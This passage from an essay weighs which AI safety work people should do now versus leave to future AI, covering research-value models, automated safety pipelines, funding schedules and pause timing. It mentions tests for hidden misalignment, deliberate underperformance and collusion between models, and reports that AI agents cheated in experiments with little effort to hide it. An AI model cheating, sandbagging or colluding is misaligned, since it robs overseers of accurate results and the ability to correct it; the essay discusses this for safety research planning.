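The amount of influence could change the split in either direction. In the equal case, if work on the last topic does three times as much good without AI help as the simple rule assumes, perhaps because few other people are working on it, its share rises from 6% to 17%. If it does only a third as much good, because worlds without that help are likely to go badly whatever anyone does, the share falls to about 2%. The author was unsure which is closer to the truth.

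People can also make AI help more likely. Suppose 20 deferrable questions each have a 50% chance of getting enough AI help to be solved, and will stay unsolved without it. A project that raises each chance to 55% would lead to one more solved question on average. Ord agreed that this kind of work could be important.

They disagreed about how high *p* can go. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that AI will do a very large amount of work on a key question in time. People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best systems, and they may need an answer earlier than expected because persuading others takes time. AI may also become excellent at engineering long before it is good at philosophy or strategy.

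The essay's reply was that a period of very rapid progress would eventually make many hard things easy, and that it is often safe to assume people will do something once it is very easy. For example, someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that, before anyone went to the Moon, people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy.

But if each of Ord's three problems has an independent 5% chance of preventing the help, *p* is only 0.95³, or about 86%. For *p* to exceed 90%, each problem's chance would have to be below about 3.5%. Two of the problems already look realistic, since OpenAI's October proofs came from a model that outsiders couldn't use, and AI is still much better at tasks with checkable answers.

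So Ord is probably right about questions that need difficult judgement. For work that a program can score, *p* can be close to 1, because AI is already doing it. In the equal case, raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the last topic's share from about 6% to about 1%.

### What early work is for

If AI will do most of the later research, people can use the time before then to make that research more productive. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that researchers should build automated pipelines now. A pipeline is a procedure that people design and AI can carry out, such as writing tests, attacking a model to find its weaknesses or watching what it does. Ideally, the whole pipeline improves as soon as a better model comes out.

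One of his examples uses a new model to help with safety work while another model monitors it:

1. Before the new model arrives, researchers prepare tests for hidden misalignment, for deliberate underperformance and for collusion between models.
2. When it arrives, they run the tests and decide which model they trust to act as the monitor.
3. They put the new model to work in procedures that are already running, such as automated attacks on other systems.

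Hobbhahn expects almost all of this preparation to become obsolete once AI does safety research as well as the best people. The preparation only has to give safety researchers a head start of a few months or years, so that each AI system can help make the next one safer right away.

He also recommends preparing good measures of progress and lists of well-defined projects. Anthropic's 2026 experiments strongly support preparing measures, because its agents succeeded where people had already built a way to score them. The experiments give less support to preparing project lists, because in the August experiment, agents that started from human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own. Lists may still help with problems that have no benchmarks or published methods to build on.

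His funding proposal limits the cost of being wrong. A funder would give a new organisation $2.5 million to automate one kind of safety work. The organisation would set aside $400,000 of this for a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last, from about $6,300 to $200,000. If the results improved predictably with more computing power, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise the organisation would close or try again with a similar budget.

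Vladimir Nesov, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), argues for starting projects that people have no hope of finishing in time, because an unfinished theory can still guide the AIs that continue the work. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. He thinks this early work is especially important for decision theory and for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals.

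A reader replied that short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful, since it takes time away from work on existing systems. A theory that points in the wrong direction could also mislead the AI that inherits it. Other readers disagreed about whether anyone would continue these projects. One thought AI companies would give computing power only to ideas their leaders respected. Another expected outside researchers to have access to nearly the best models and pursue the ideas themselves.

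Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis offers some support for Nesov's advice, because it built on human work from decades earlier. But unpublished work couldn't have helped, so a researcher who follows the advice should write up partial results and failed attempts as clearly as possible.

Nesov's unfinished theories are useful if AI help arrives, while Ord's hedge, a simple plan for a few dozen people, is useful if it doesn't. The best design for a project will usually differ between these two cases, so a researcher should decide which one the project is for.

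### Does AI add to human research or multiply it?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), explains why people disagree so much about the value of early research. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain amount of work, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI do it, so human work today is a small part of the total. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge the work of AI, so the better they understand a problem, the more they get out of every AI researcher.

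The choice of model changes Ord's rule. Let *h* be human understanding and *A* the amount of AI work. If the two add up, the value of research is ln(*h* + *A*), and a large *A* makes extra human understanding almost worthless. If they multiply, the value is

ln(*h*·*A*) = ln *h* + ln *A*,

and extra understanding is worth just as much however large *A* becomes. The discount of 1 − *p* disappears completely.

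The additive model probably fits well-defined tasks better. For example, Anthropic's agents beat the best human ideas on known alignment failures without an expert guiding each step. The multiplicative model better fits tasks that require judgement, such as noticing that a good score is misleading.

One reader of his post doubted that expert supervision would stay scarce for long. The reader expected a lack of safe ways to use powerful AI to be a bigger obstacle, and so preferred work on overseeing AI, which would help every field at once. This reader named three kinds of problem to work on before AI takes over most of the research:

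- Problems that people must solve before they can use AI for research safely.
- Problems that AI will do little to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions.
- Problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones that AI can speed up.

Conceptual work is easy to overlook. Researchers who study the inside of AI models don't agree on what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour. Once they have a precise definition, AI can search for explanations that satisfy it. A few years of this work could therefore make a great deal of later research much easier.

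If AI could soon take over someone's current project, and nobody needs the results before then, that person has a good reason to switch to one of these problems. But good concepts are hard to develop without also running experiments, and forecasts of what AI will automate first are unreliable.

Under Ord's rule, someone who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 should use the average, 0.7. Work today then keeps 30% of its value, compared with 10% for someone who is sure that *p* is 0.9. A sensible mix of research therefore shifts towards work that AI can't do soon, but still includes some work that it may soon be able to do.

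### Problems that remain after alignment

Even if researchers solve alignment, people could misuse AI, mistreat AI systems that can suffer, or gradually lose their influence over society. Direct research seems unlikely to solve these problems within ten years, and some resemble philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years.

A good future may also depend on solving all of these problems. If there were five, each with an independent 20% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all five would be about one in 3,000. That favours work that helps with every problem at once. People could pause AI development, or stop at AI of roughly human ability and use it to study these questions before anyone builds something stronger.

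The second plan is attractive because an AI that equals people in every field should be able to answer any question they can. But AI will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy, so without a pause it could produce superintelligence before answering the philosophical questions. Even people who want to leave all the philosophy to AI therefore need to lay the groundwork for a pause now.

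### When funders should spend their money

Unlike researchers' time, funders' money can be saved for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how fast funders should spend it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across most fields.

In their model, a single funder earns a return on its savings. Each year it can spend on safety research or on gaining influence over how companies develop AI, both of which make the world better prepared. As preparation increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For each spending plan, the model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, then adds up the results. The best plan is the one with the highest total.

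The table shows the approximate share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030, depending on the median date for AGI.

| Difficulty of success | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

At the time, funders of this work were spending at most 3% a year. An earlier date for AGI favours faster spending in every row. The effect is largest when success is hard, because a funder with plenty of time does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

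AI timelines matter enough to be worth investigating. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found that a funder who was nearly certain of a medium timeline, then learned it was short, would do 40% better by changing its plan. In the reverse case, the gain would be 20%.

Readers found errors in the 2022 model. The model allows for a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI that lets the funder spend its remaining money quickly. One error made the value of this late spending depend on whether money was measured in dollars or millions of dollars, though the choice of unit should make no difference. The main results assume no spending after the alarm, so this error doesn't affect them.

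For today's funders, a more serious problem is that the model leaves out labour. Tristan Cook raised this himself when discussing what happens if AI automates science shortly before AGI arrives. Funders could then buy research much more cheaply, which is a reason to save. However, he thinks money will most likely be of little use after superintelligence, so he favours giving more aggressively.

Whether to spend money now or later depends on what it buys. Saving some for AI-run experiments makes sense while their price is falling, but funding for people and institutions is harder to postpone. *we need unhobbled donors* points out that organisations ideally need years to build a track record and earn the trust of policymakers, and that a late donation can't easily replace those years.

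Funders also have to allow for several possible AGI arrival dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighting each timeline by its probability multiplied by how much good the money would do in it. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving soon and a 70% chance of arriving later, but money does half as much good in the later case, the two deserve similar weight, 0.30 and 0.35. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that this uncertainty matters even more for how a community divides its work than for what one person does.

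### Early or late within the period of rapid progress

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company could divide computing power, rather than donations, among serving customers, making AI more capable and safety research. It covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates programming and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company goes at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project.

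Safety research in the model lowers the danger from every later system, so early results protect against more. Suppose the company pauses development for a month and continues its safety research. The benefit is

*m*·*A* − *w*,

where *A* is the total danger still ahead, *m* is the fraction of it that a month's research removes, and *w* is the danger from keeping the current system running during that month. A total danger *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to 1.386. At the start, the benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

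A pause is worth less the later it starts, because the current system is more dangerous by then and safety research has less future danger left to prevent. A pause that starts after about 16 months does more harm than good. Pausing for a full year at the start and moving the computing for capability research to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15%, and no later start does better.

Stronger AI could reverse this result if it made safety research much more productive. The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), looks at how a company should divide computing between safety and customers over the same 18 months. In its main example, the ratio of safety to customer computing should fall over time. The ratio would rise only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled, and even that might not be enough. In Greenblatt's optimistic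 example, AI speeds up researchers threefold at first and tenfold later, a 3.3-fold increase that is barely above the minimum.

Other assumptions favour a later pause. Bostrom (2026) finds that developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment would be best for many values of his model's inputs. He counts the benefits to people alive today, many of whom would die during a long delay. Gan's calculation is focused far more on catastrophe than on those benefits.

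Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the percentages are only illustrative. Early research also has an advantage only if its results still work on stronger systems.

### What to do now, what to prepare and what to leave

The next table applies these arguments to eight kinds of alignment work. "Now" means people should do the work today. "Prepare" means they should do enough for AI to take over later. "Leave" means AI should do most of the work, now or when it is able to.

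| Work | Deadline | Needs calendar time? | Easy to check? | Use to later AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing the first AI researchers | Before people rely on them | Some | Partly | High | Now |
| Designing measures | Before AI trains against them | Some | No | High | Now |
| Basic concepts | Before AI takes over conceptual research | Probably a lot | No | High if correct | Now |
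| Agreements and institutions | Before AI is dangerous | A lot | No | Low | Now |
| Research pipelines | Before each new model | A little | Mostly | High but brief | Prepare |
| Long theoretical projects | Before superintelligence | A lot | Rarely | High if AI continues them | Prepare |
| Tuning against known tests | Before each release | Very little | Yes | Low | Leave |
| Detailed plans for superintelligence | Before superintelligence | A little | No | Low | Leave |

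Oversight comes first because every plan to leave work to AI depends on it. Anthropic's agents have already cheated in experiments, and people caught them partly because the agents made little effort to hide it. One of Gietelink Oldenziel's readers objected that nobody has a scientific way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so researchers can't know when oversight is good enough. That makes it harder to decide when to stop working on oversight, but researchers can still find and fix obvious weaknesses.

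People disagree about how much of the measurement work AI can take over. Hobbhahn thinks AI could build and maintain millions of good tests at least one generation before it can automate AI research in general. Cotton-Barratt thinks deciding what to measure is often the hardest part of an experiment. Both could be right, because building a thousand test scenarios is a different job from deciding whether they measure honesty. People should concentrate on the second job.

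The case for working on basic concepts now is less certain. Developing them may take many years, with each step depending on the last, and without them AI has no clear target to work toward. But this research is some of the slowest and hardest to evaluate, so people could spend years on the wrong ideas. Anyone who expects AI to become good at conceptual work soon would put less effort into it now. A fairly small group trying varied approaches seems reasonable, since adding people doesn't speed up steps that must be done in order.

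The case for starting early is strongest for agreements and institutions, because AI does little to speed up negotiations. The main dispute is about what the agreements should contain, such as whether to slow AI development or stop it. Preparatory work, such as developing ways to verify compliance, would be useful in either case.

Pipelines deserve only moderate effort because they quickly become obsolete. But the deadlines are close, since someone needs to have a basic version working when each new model arrives. Parts that need a lot of programming can often wait until AI makes programming easier. People who expect the research window to last only a few months would build pipelines now, because they would have no time later.

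For long theoretical projects, it is enough to define the problem, record what has failed and make the results easy for an AI to use. If short timelines make this research ten times less useful, it should get only a small share of the effort. Someone who accepts the multiplicative model would give it a much larger share, because human understanding keeps its value under that model.

Tuning against known tests is the clearest case for leaving work to AI, which already does it for a few dollars an hour. People still have to check that a better score means better behaviour, and to do more of the work when they discover a failure that no benchmark covers.

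The advice to leave detailed plans for superintelligence until later is the most disputed. Under Ord's rule, a topic five times as important as others could deserve a quarter of the effort even if AI help is 90% likely. A better reason to wait than the prospect of AI help is that people know so little about the systems involved that a year of planning would probably achieve very little. This doesn't apply to simple emergency plans, which people might need if AI help never comes. Someone who expects a sudden jump to superintelligence, or takes seriously Christiano's one-in-three chance of it within a year, has good reason to start on emergency plans today.
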